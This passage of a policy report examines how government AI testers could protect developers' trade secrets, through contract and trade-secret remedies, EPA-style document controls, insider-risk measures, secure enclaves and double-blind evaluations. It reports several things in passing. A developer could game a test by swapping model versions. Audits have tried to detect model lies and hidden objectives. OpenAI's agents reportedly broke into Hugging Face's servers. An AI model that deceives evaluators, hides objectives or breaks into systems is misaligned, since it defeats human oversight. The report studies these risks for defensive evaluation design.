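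Companies that rely on an unwritten promise take a larger risk. Vanda argued that the FDA had made an implied contract by accepting its applications, but the court dismissed that claim. In the Federal Circuit's *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, a technology company established an implied promise of secrecy after the government published a synopsis of the company's work in a trade publication, but it received nothing because it could not prove damages. The company in the 2010 ruling also received nothing. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (2013) found that the government had breached the agreement, but that the company would have lost the money anyway.

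A developer negotiating with CAISI should therefore ask for a CRADA or another expressly binding document that makes the agency responsible for its contractors' leaks and provides for money damages. It needs to settle these terms before the test, because a court will not normally order the government to perform a contract.

### Suing the contractor, and the special rule for tax records

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret. It does not create a right to sue over lawful government activity. A leak may well be unlawful, but courts allow suits against the government only when Congress has clearly waived sovereign immunity, and the Act contains no such waiver.

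The Act is much more useful against a contractor. A company can recover its actual losses and any additional gains the contractor made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the contractor acted willfully and maliciously, the judge can add up to twice that amount. Unlike a prosecutor under the theft statute, the company does not have to prove that the leaker meant to benefit anyone. Contractors sometimes share the government's immunity for work that an agency instructed them to do, but an unauthorized leak would be unlikely to qualify.

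The company can also sue a competitor that uses the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone leaked it. This may be the most valuable claim, because a court can order the competitor to stop using the secret, and the competitor can probably afford to pay damages, while an individual tester almost certainly cannot.

Congress has made it easier to recover money for leaked tax records. Under section 7431 of the tax code, a taxpayer can sue the United States when a federal employee knowingly or negligently discloses a return. The taxpayer receives $1,000 for each unauthorized disclosure or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A judge can add punitive damages to the actual losses if the disclosure was willful or grossly negligent. A taxpayer can collect the $1,000 without proving any loss. A similar rule for trade secrets would have helped the companies that proved a breach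 and got nothing.

Even under this law, a taxpayer whose records are leaked by a contractor or anyone else who is not a federal employee must sue the leaker, not the government. Ken Griffin, a hedge fund founder whose records Littlejohn had leaked, sued the Internal Revenue Service anyway and argued that Littlejohn had in effect been its employee. Griffin dropped the case in 2024 after the agency publicly apologized, so the court never made a final ruling on whether Littlejohn counted as an employee.

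### An illustrative calculation of a lost head start

Suppose a training method leaks from a test of a model made by Alder, the invented company in the earlier FOIA example. The figures are invented except the discount rate, which comes from *Spectrum*. The method earns Alder an extra $40 million in profit a month while no competitor has it. After the leak, competitors need two months to adapt it to their own models. Without the leak, they would have discovered it themselves after L months, so L is Alder's original lead.

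Alder loses the extra profit from month 3 to month L. If the money would have arrived at the end of each month, its value on the day of the leak, in millions of dollars, is:

40/1.17^(3/12) + 40/1.17^(4/12) + … + 40/1.17^(L/12)

| Original lead | Months of profit lost | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | $0 |
| 3 months | 1 | $38 million |
| 6 months | 4 | $151 million |
| 12 months | 10 | $363 million |
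| 24 months | 22 | $740 million |

Doubling the lead from six months to twelve multiplies the damages by 2.4, because the two months that competitors need to adapt the method are a smaller share of a longer lead. If AI speeds up research enough that competitors would have found the method in six months instead of twelve, Alder's claim shrinks by more than half.

There seems to be no good public evidence on how long such a lead lasts. Alder's expert would probably say 24 months and the government's expert three, so their estimates would differ by about $700 million. In *Spectrum*, the experts' estimates differed by a factor of 3.6, even though the Air Force's purchasing plans were in evidence.

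The court would try to estimate how long Alder's lead seemed likely to last on the day of the leak. If a buyer that day would have seen an even chance of a three-month or twelve-month lead, the value would be the average of the amounts for each, about $201 million. Alder might still get that amount even if a competitor independently discovered the method soon afterwards. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, restricted the use of hindsight in a dispute over the government's copying of military health software. It also rejected damages against the government beyond compensation, according to the National Law Review's *Book of Wisdom Has Limits* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Copyright Judgment Against U.S. Government* (2026) reports that the court threw out an award of nearly $12.7 million.

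### Fixed damages, indemnity and insurance

Congress could set fixed damages for leaks from AI tests so that companies would not have to prove how long their competitive lead would have lasted. None of the main bills appears to do this. The $1,000 in the tax law would be too little to matter to a frontier developer, and any single larger sum would be too much for a harmless memo and too little for a stolen model. A schedule with different amounts for weights, methods and test reports would work better. It would give companies a reason to exaggerate what they had shown the testers, so both sides should agree on a list of what will be shared before the test starts.

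An agency could also make its contractor promise to pay for any leak. This promise, called an indemnity, would encourage the contractor to supervise its staff, but it is worth only as much as the contractor can pay. The Treasury contracts that Booz Allen lost were worth only $21 million in total, a small fraction of most of the damages in the table, and a non-profit evaluator would have far less to offer. If every contractor had to accept unlimited liability, only the largest firms could afford to test models, and they are not necessarily the best at it.

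Insurance could cover part of the gap. An insurer might also require better security before selling a policy, which would help even if nobody ever made a claim. But at an assumed 2% chance of a $363 million loss, an insurer would need to charge about $7.3 million per test to break even, and nobody knows whether the real chance is close to 2%. Insurers would probably offer policies with low limits, and many existing cyber policies exclude the value of lost trade secrets.

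The government could pay for losses above the insurance limit, but then taxpayers would be compensating some of the world's richest companies. The amounts could be large. Jerome Stevens, for example, sought more than $1.3 billion over the secrets of a single drug. Federal law also generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so an agency cannot simply promise to cover any loss.

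The objection is a better argument for capping compensation than for refusing it. The public benefits from the tests, and the company cannot control how officials store its files. If the company bears the whole loss, it has more reason to refuse a deep test or to show the testers as little as possible. Taxpayers would pay only after a leak, so the cost would be small if the agencies are as careful as they promise.

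A standing Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the United States, so the office that lost the secret may not notice the cost. Congress could make the testing agency pay the first few million dollars of any judgment from its own budget, which would give its managers a reason to care about access controls. The amount would have to be modest, because managers who feared for their budget might stop doing difficult tests.

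Liability could also discourage useful conversations. The Congressional Research Service warns that if drug makers can win takings claims, the FDA may change how it communicates with generic manufacturers, and fewer drugs may reach patients. AI testers who find the same flaw in two companies' models should be able to warn both. A compensation law could protect such warnings by exempting what the testers discovered themselves, as long as they did not reveal how either company built its safeguards.

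## Which training and access rules would keep staff and contractors from leaking?

The government has decades of experience keeping one company's secrets from its rivals, because chemical makers have long given their formulas to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a manufacturer must notify the agency before it makes a new chemical, and the notice often contains what the agency calls confidential business information (CBI). EPA's *TSCA CBI Protection Manual* (2003) contains instructions for staff and contractors on how to handle this information. The agency still uses the manual, according to a recent paperwork filing, EPA's *Request for Contractor Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information (CBI)*.

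### One formula's path through the EPA

When a company sends EPA the formula for a new coating, for example, a document control officer checks that the document is complete, stamps and numbers it, and attaches a green cover sheet. The officer also logs the date, sender, page count and a short description. The document goes into a locked storage area, and staff can normally work on it electronically only on computers that are not connected to the internet. EPA may have relaxed that rule, because its *TSCA CBI Training* now lists lessons on a virtual desktop, which staff may use only in private spaces.

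A chemist who wants to read the formula must be on an access list that the agency reissues every month. To get on it, the chemist reads the manual, watches a half-hour security briefing and signs a confidentiality agreement, and a supervisor confirms that the job requires access. The document officer checks the list before lending a document and records the loan, which can last up to a year. Every year the chemist must watch the briefing again and account for each borrowed document. Anyone who is 30 days late loses access and has to start over.

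If another site needs the document, a document officer sends it to the document officer there in two wrappers, with nothing on the outer one to show what is inside. When nobody needs the document any more, a document officer shreds it, records the date and keeps the green cover sheet as evidence for the next full audit, which happens every four years for federal offices and every year for contractors.

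The one large exception to the tracking is the chemist's own notes and drafts. They do not go into the log while they stay with the chemist or another cleared person who can store them properly, and the chemist can destroy them without telling anyone. In an AI test, much of the sensitive material would be in notes like these, such as a tester's summary of an engineer's explanation or a list of prompts that got past the safeguards.

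Sixteen contractors have access, with 288 cleared employees in total. For each firm, an EPA official has to explain why the contract requires access. The firm must accept special contract clauses and appoint its own document officer. If it wants to keep documents on its premises, inspectors check the building, including the hinge pins on the doors. Its employees also need a background check, but according to the manual this usually happens several weeks after they get access, which would be too late for someone reading an AI training recipe.

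The agency must tell the affected companies at least five business days before a contractor gets access. The notice names the contractor and explains what it will see, why, where and for how long. EPA's *Access to Confidential Business Information*, for example, announced that Deaf Access Solutions, a sign-language interpreting firm, would get access no sooner than seven days after publication. Companies can comment, though the manual gives them no veto. Such a notice would help an AI company, which may know that a proposed tester also works for its main competitor.

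An employee who thinks a document is missing, or that the wrong person has seen it, must tell a supervisor within one working day and write a report within two. If investigators think a loss or improper disclosure is likely, they phone the company within two working days. The Internal Revenue Service took far longer to work out whose records Charles Littlejohn had stolen. A log of who borrowed each document should make it much easier to work out whose records were taken, at least for documents in the log.

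### What auditors have found

No published audit appears to have tested the whole system. The best evidence would be the annual report the manual requires, which lists violations by type, but recent editions do not seem to be public. Audits of related systems have had mixed results.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Still Unable to Validate that Contractors Received Role-Based Training* (2019) looked at security training for contractors who help run the agency's computers. Only 7 of 21 offices fully certified that their contractors had completed it. The chemical safety office was one of the seven, which is somewhat reassuring. But only 4 of the 15 contracts auditors examined required the training. Officials overseeing the contracts said they did not know the rule or did not think it was their job to put it in the contracts. Fox News' *Obama EPA did not do background checks on hundreds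 of cyber contractors* describes a similar lapse in screening.

The online portal through which companies send data to the agency had more serious problems. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Central Data Exchange System* (2025) found more than 85,000 inactive accounts that the agency had not disabled. Fourteen weaknesses that an outside assessor had reported in March 2022, two of them high-risk, were still unresolved in April 2024. The portal is separate from the isolated network, so these flaws do not show that an intruder could have reached the stored formulas. But the isolated network does not protect trade secrets while companies are sending them to the agency.

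The isolated systems have had problems too. According to AgencyIQ's *EPA OIG chides EPA for consistency and transparency in decisions*, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found the program's record-keeping systems "often inaccessible". Before September 2021, its confidential systems also could not properly track edits to some records. Staff who cannot get into a secure system are likely to do the work somewhere easier to access.

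Auditors have also criticized the agency for too much secrecy. A 2010 inspector general's report, summarized in Bergeson & Campbell's *OIG Report Concludes EPA Needs Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its TSCA Responsibilities*, found that the agency's procedures were "predisposed to protect industry information".

None of these controls prevents a lawful release. In January 2026, the EPA told companies that it would give their unredacted notices to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, according to Keller and Heckman's *CBI in the Crosshairs* (2026). The companies had 30 days to challenge this in court. The plaintiffs and their lawyers must keep the information confidential and return or destroy it within 90 days after the case ends, but a lawyer writing on Mondaq considers these terms much weaker than the EPA's own protections.

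Secrecy claims also expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension at least 30 days before then. EPA warns that it may publish the information without further notice once a claim expires. Ten years is much longer than most AI secrets would need. Two or three years would usually be enough, after which the testing office could delete its files.

### Where the general federal rules stop

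The EPA's system exists because of one statute, but an AI testing office would mostly rely on government-wide rules, which don't fully cover contractors with commercial clients. Suppose Birch, an invented firm, tests a model for CAISI. The model comes from Alder, the invented company in earlier examples, and Birch also advises Alder's competitor, Cedar.

The rules on controlled unclassified information (32 CFR part 2002) cover unclassified material that a law or government-wide policy protects. Alder's secrets should qualify because the Trade Secrets Act protects them. Agencies must mark such material, store it securely and train staff at least every two years. But agencies may share it for any "lawful government purpose", which is a looser test than needing it for a specific task. CAISI could tighten this by marking a document for named people only. The rules bind Birch only through a contract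 or other agreement, and they do not forbid it to work for Cedar.

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets security requirements for contractors' own computers when they hold this kind of information. The 2024 revision has 97 requirements, including access limits, activity logs and multi-factor login. Defense contracts routinely require compliance with an earlier version. Civilian agencies have generally had to write the standard into individual contracts, although federal purchasing officials proposed a common clause in January 2025. A firm can meet all the requirements and still assign the same engineer to both CAISI and Cedar in the same week.

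Federal purchasing rules on conflicts of interest come closer to addressing the problem. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising an agency must agree with those companies to protect it and use it only for the agency's work. Alder could sue Birch for breaking such an agreement. But the rules are meant mainly to keep bidding for government contracts fair, so they barely cover a contractor's private clients. A separate clause requires contractors to screen employees for personal conflicts, but it covers people who help agencies buy things, which model testers don't do.

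Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in 2011 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, requires insider-risk programs at agencies that use classified networks. The programs monitor activity on those networks and combine it with information from personnel and security offices. Cleared contractors have similar duties. If Birch tests Alder's model on an ordinary office network, the order does not require anyone to watch for unusual downloads. Even on a classified network, monitoring would not reveal what Birch's engineer tells Cedar. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's hacking tools five years after the order, so having a formal program is not enough to prevent leaks.

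CAISI could close most of these gaps with a contract that requires Birch to list its AI clients, keep the people who test Alder's model away from Cedar's work for a year, and tell Alder about the clients and the separation before the test. A complete ban on commercial clients would be safer, but it might leave CAISI with testers who have never worked on a frontier model.

### When testers change jobs

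People have already moved between AI companies and the government in both directions. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, the predecessor's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that either misused confidential information. Both moves were natural, because few people understand frontier models well and most of the jobs for them are at AI companies.

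Ethics law only partly restricts federal testers from moving to AI companies. A federal employee must stop working on a company's test once they start negotiating for a job there. After leaving, the employee can never represent the company to the government about a test in which they played a substantial part. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. But none of these rules stops a tester from joining the company's research team the day after leaving government, and the rules generally do not apply to a contractor's staff.

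The rules for people coming into government guard against favoritism. Someone who arrives from Cedar normally has to stay out of matters involving Cedar for a year, and has to sell any Cedar shares or avoid decisions that would affect their value. But once the shares are gone, these rules do not clearly stop the same person from testing Alder's model in the first week, learning its secrets and later returning to Cedar.

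A departing tester can keep using general skills, such as a better sense of where safeguards tend to fail. Courts usually protect a trade secret even if the tester memorized it, so rebuilding Alder's classifier from memory could be misappropriation. General skill is hard to separate from trade secrets when a tester has read five companies' methods and no longer remembers which idea came from which company. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot forbid a person to take a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

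A long ban on working for any AI company would give more protection, but it would probably drive away the people CAISI most needs. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, uses federal payroll data to show that salaries bunched just below the level at which the one-year lobbying restriction begins. In the agencies where the effect was strongest, it estimates that about a third of regulators gave up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. If people will accept lower pay to escape a one-year limit on contacts, a two-year ban on employment would surely deter many applicants.

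A few months of paid leave before joining a competitor would be a reasonable compromise for testers who have read training methods. At a salary of $200,000, three months would cost $50,000. Much of what a tester knows about an unreleased model would be public by the end of the leave, though a good training method could stay valuable for longer.

### Does training work?

The best recent experiment on security training found very little benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They randomly assigned employees either to a control group that got no training or to groups in which anyone who fell for an email saw one of several kinds of training page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than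 the control group's. People who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, which probably explains part of the result. The content of the email mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an email password, but about 31% fell for one about vacation policy. An earlier study by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It also found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant to phishing, though warnings on suspicious emails did help.

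A small reduction in phishing risk could matter in a hospital system with thousands of staff, but it does not make a small team safe. Suppose each of 30 testers has a 5% chance of falling for a given phishing email. The chance that at least one does is 79%. If training lowers each tester's risk by 1.7 points, to 3.3%, the chance that at least one is fooled drops to 63%. An agency still has to assume that someone will click, and limit what an intruder can reach from that person's account.

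The result applies well to annual videos and to attacks that rely on hurry or distraction. It applies less well to rules that people could not guess, such as which chatbot the office has approved or whether a tester may discuss a test result with the NSA. A short lesson can teach those rules and help show later that an employee knew a disclosure was forbidden, which matters under the Trade Secrets Act. There seems to be no comparable experiment on confidentiality training in government. Training would hardly have stopped a deliberate leaker like Littlejohn.

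### Comparing training with other controls

| Control | Careless upload to a chatbot | Deliberate copying | Secret carried in memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Helps people who did not know the rule | Little effect | Little effect | About an hour per person |
| Need-to-know limits | Fewer people can make the mistake | Less to copy | Fewer people know the secret | Testers may miss connections |
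| Logging | Speeds up the response | Can deter or catch a thief | Shows who read what | Someone has to review the logs |
| Two-person approval | Works if software blocks unapproved transfers | The thief needs an accomplice or a workaround | No effect | Delay |
| Review before publication | No effect | No effect on secret leaks | Catches slips in papers and talks | Delay and possible censorship |

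Need-to-know limits look like the most worthwhile control here because they are the only one that reduces how many people can remember a secret. But a tester who sees only the model's answers may not realize that a result contradicts something in the training records. A sensible arrangement would give one or two people access to all the material and everyone else only the part they need.

Two-person approval suits exports, such as moving a file off the test network, but it is much weaker if too many people can bypass it. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied a large number of its files. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency still had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

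Intelligence agencies already require employees to submit their writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A similar rule for AI testers would catch someone who planned to describe a company's method in a conference talk without realizing it was secret. Reviewers could also use the rule to bury an embarrassing result, so they should have a deadline and be allowed to remove only protected details. The company should be able to suggest cuts, but an official outside the test team should decide whether to make them.

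### A 30-day test, day by day

A test of Alder's model under the June 2026 executive order, with twelve testers, could use these controls:

- Before the test: Alder and the agency agree on what Alder will share. Alder gets the testers' names, employers and recent AI clients, with five business days to object. Background checks finish before anyone gets access. Each tester spends an hour practicing on examples from this test, such as deciding whether an engineer's remark may go into a report.
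- Day 1: The agency opens individual accounts. All twelve testers can query the model, but only two can read Alder's training records. The test network blocks public chatbots and AI coding assistants, because an assistant that helps write a test script may send nearby files to its developer. Testers can instead use an open-weight model on the agency's own machines.
- Days 2 to 7: Testing begins. Notes stay on the test network and go into the log, unlike the EPA's working papers. A reviewer from outside the team looks at the access logs every day for large searches or files that a tester had no reason to open.
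- Day 8: The reviewer closes accounts nobody has used and reads a sample of what testers typed into the approved AI tool. The aim is to find misunderstandings early, so a first harmless mistake leads to a conversation and not a punishment.
- Days 9 to 20: Testers record working jailbreaks in a separate file that only four people can open. Sending one to Alder's engineers or another agency requires two approvals, and someone is on call to give them, since a dangerous flaw should not wait for a signature.
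- Days 21 to 25: The team writes its report, with the conclusions in one document and Alder's confidential details in another. Most officials receive only the first.
- Days 26 to 28: Alder checks the draft for secrets and proposes cuts, with a reason for each. It cannot change the conclusions.
- Day 29: Testers account for every file, notebook and saved chat. The agency deletes spare copies, including the AI tool's history. Federal records law may require it to keep the official file, which goes into an archive with two named custodians.
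- Day 30: All accounts close. Testers sign a statement of what they must keep confidential, and Alder receives a list of everything the agency has kept.

The daily log review would probably be the first thing to lapse. It is dull and rarely finds anything, and an agency short of AI experts will be tempted to give the reviewer other work. Software could flag unusual activity, but a person still has to follow up, and a careful thief may not set off any alerts. The agency could test the reviewer by having a trusted employee occasionally make a suspicious search.

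## Can a model be tested without handing over its secrets?

Testers can learn a great deal about a model without taking a copy of it, so the weights are the easiest secret to protect. Training methods and risk analyses are harder to protect because a tester who needs them has to read them.

The tester has secrets too, mainly the test questions. A company that sees them might train its next model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. Companies and governments have used four arrangements, which differ in how much leaves the company.

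### Questions sent to the company's servers

In most outside testing, the model runs on the company's machines, and the tester sends prompts over the internet and gets answers back, much as an ordinary user would. A careless or dishonest tester could leak those answers, any jailbreaks, and the existence of an unreleased model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists other things that people have extracted this way, including passages from a model's training data.

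The company can read every question a tester sends to its model. Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set to avoid exposing their fully private puzzles.

A company that knows the test can also cheat. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognized the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would not need such clues, because it knows when the test is happening and could connect the tester to a different version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This would help only if the tester could check that the number belonged to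 the model that was running.

### Testing on the company's premises

Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, at the company's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditors would have to trust the summary. With either method, the files stay in the building. The auditors could still leak whatever they remember or write down, which makes training methods the main worry. The company could leak the auditors' questions and would also see which files interested them.

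Working on site can give the company a lot of control over the investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Those terms protected OpenAI's secrets well, but they would not suit a government that wanted to find problems the company had not mentioned. An agency could reject all three terms and still keep the company's files on site.

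### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The company puts in its model, the tester puts in the questions, and neither sees what the other supplied. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the balances, outputs which is larger and deletes everything, and they run it in an enclave.

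The protection works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
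3. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints.
4. Each side compares them with the fingerprints of the software it agreed to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public code and get the same result.
5. If they match, each side sends in its secrets through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat this scheme, according to Trask and colleagues. Users also have to trust the chip's lowest layers of software, which the manufacturer keeps secret. Researchers have extracted secrets from past enclaves by observing side effects of a computation, such as its timing, or by interfering with the hardware. Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it.

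An enclave also runs whatever program the two sides approved. If the tester's program outputs the weights as its "result", encryption won't stop it. Both sides therefore have to check the code and limit what it can output. Even then, the tester could leak the results, and each side could leak what it learned from reading the other's code.

### The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, explain that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The trial went like this:

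1. Each organization set up a server with its "secret" and a fake version in the same format. OpenMined's software, PySyft, connected the servers to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that used an Nvidia H100 chip.
2. A researcher studied the fake versions and wrote the test code, along with rules for what could go in and come out.
3. Both organizations read the code, could check the enclave's fingerprints for themselves, and approved the test.
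4. The servers sent the model and the biology questions into the enclave.
5. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting whatever remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. People spent about 27 minutes of that preparing and approving the test. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. At that rate, a red-teamer who changed the code twenty times would need about nine hours for preparation and approvals, though repeat approvals would probably go faster. The procedure therefore suits a fixed list of questions much better than an improvised attack.

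Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the code that fed the biology questions to the model, though not the questions themselves. The institute could see the model's entire architecture but not its weights. Exposing the architecture did not matter for GPT-2, whose design is public, but it would for most frontier models.

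Trask and colleagues list other obstacles to testing frontier models. These models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. The two sides would also have to schedule large jobs and agree on who pays for them. Speed is a smaller problem because the enclave itself slows the chip by less than 5%.

### A larger trial with real secrets

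The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, tested it with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content.

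Neither tester saw the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff could still have leaked the answers, because they decrypted and graded them.

The technical report also describes a way to hide code. Each side can black out the secret parts of its program, and software then checks that those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as basic arithmetic from public libraries. Google's code for running Gemini could not pass this check because replacing its proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical fingerprint. Google's own service signed and verified the fingerprints.

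Google therefore owned the model, the cloud, the verification service and some code that no outsider had inspected. The arrangement protected Google's weights from AVERI well and kept the prompts out of Google's training data in the normal course of business, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat. Running the test on another company's cloud would partly solve that problem. Most of the report's authors work for Google or OpenMined and have an interest in the method's success, but they describe these gaps openly.

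The other limit is model size. The trial used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would need at least 25 such chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as the next step, but they consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing speed. NIST is also collaborating with OpenMined to use PySyft in evaluations, so the method could reach US government tests.

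### A copy on a government network

Officials may put classified material only on computers that the government has approved for it. Classified test questions therefore cannot go to a company's ordinary servers or to an enclave on an ordinary commercial cloud, however good the encryption is. The model has to be moved to approved computers for the test.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Secrecy is also a problem with the classified cyber benchmarks under the June 2026 executive order. Cooley's *AI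 Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts these benchmarks with the European Union's public criteria for classifying AI by risk.

Companies have also put leading models on government machines for work other than safety tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that serves researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The announcement gives no details of how the laboratory protects the weights.

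If the government holds an ordinary copy of the weights, an administrator, a rogue tester or an intruder could leak the whole model. The company may not be able to see who is using the copy or switch it off. The security of the government's test questions, however, depends only on its own network.

An enclave inside a classified facility could protect both sides. The questions would stay on an approved network, and the agency's administrators could not read the weights. No public trial appears to have tested this setup. Enclaves are weakest against whoever physically holds the machine, which here would be the agency, and the NSA employs some of the world's best hackers. But a thief is more likely to be a single employee acting alone, and an enclave would make theft much harder for that person.

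Officials can sometimes avoid the problem by converting a secret into a less sensitive form. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. The company built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, but on real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic did not have to show officials its users' conversations, and the NNSA kept its classified information secret. This approach works for building a safeguard, but the agency still needed a secure environment to test the model's nuclear knowledge.

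### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a thief inside a testing office wants to send out the weights of that 2-trillion-parameter model. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The office could limit the connection's speed or cap how much data leaves each day.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day |
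|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | About 44 hours | 2,000 days |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| A training method on one page | About 3 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |

A thief who could copy the whole model over a weekend without the cap would need about five and a half years with it, and by then the model would be obsolete. The cap works only if all data leaving the room is subject to it, because someone could otherwise carry out a 2-terabyte drive in a pocket.

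The limit of one gigabyte a day would hardly affect a tester who needs only text, since a gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words, but it would severely restrict one who studies the model's internal activity. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), one token generates 3.2 megabytes. The tester could then take out the records for only about 312 tokens a day, which is less than a page of text. They would have to analyze the records where the model runs and take out only the conclusions.

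The cap does not protect the training method. It would allow more than 300,000 such pages a day, and a tester could memorize one.

### What testers miss from outside

Goyal and colleagues ran three simulated audits to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They trained small programs to act as the auditor and varied each program's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. They scored two of the audits on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

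In the first audit, the program estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Making more queries helped much more than seeing inside the model, which added little because the model's answers already contained the necessary information.

The second audit is the closest to a company swapping models during a government test. In it, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to every layer raised the average score to roughly 0.7.

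The third audit looked for lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers. With access to only the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding deeper layers improved the average score very little. A company might therefore satisfy this kind of auditor by revealing the activity of one layer and keeping the rest private.

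Even with full access, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. More access sometimes made the result worse. The first two audits also used tiny models, and none of the three measured skill at hacking or biology. The study is therefore good evidence that how much access a test needs depends on the question, but weak evidence about how much a weapons test needs. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

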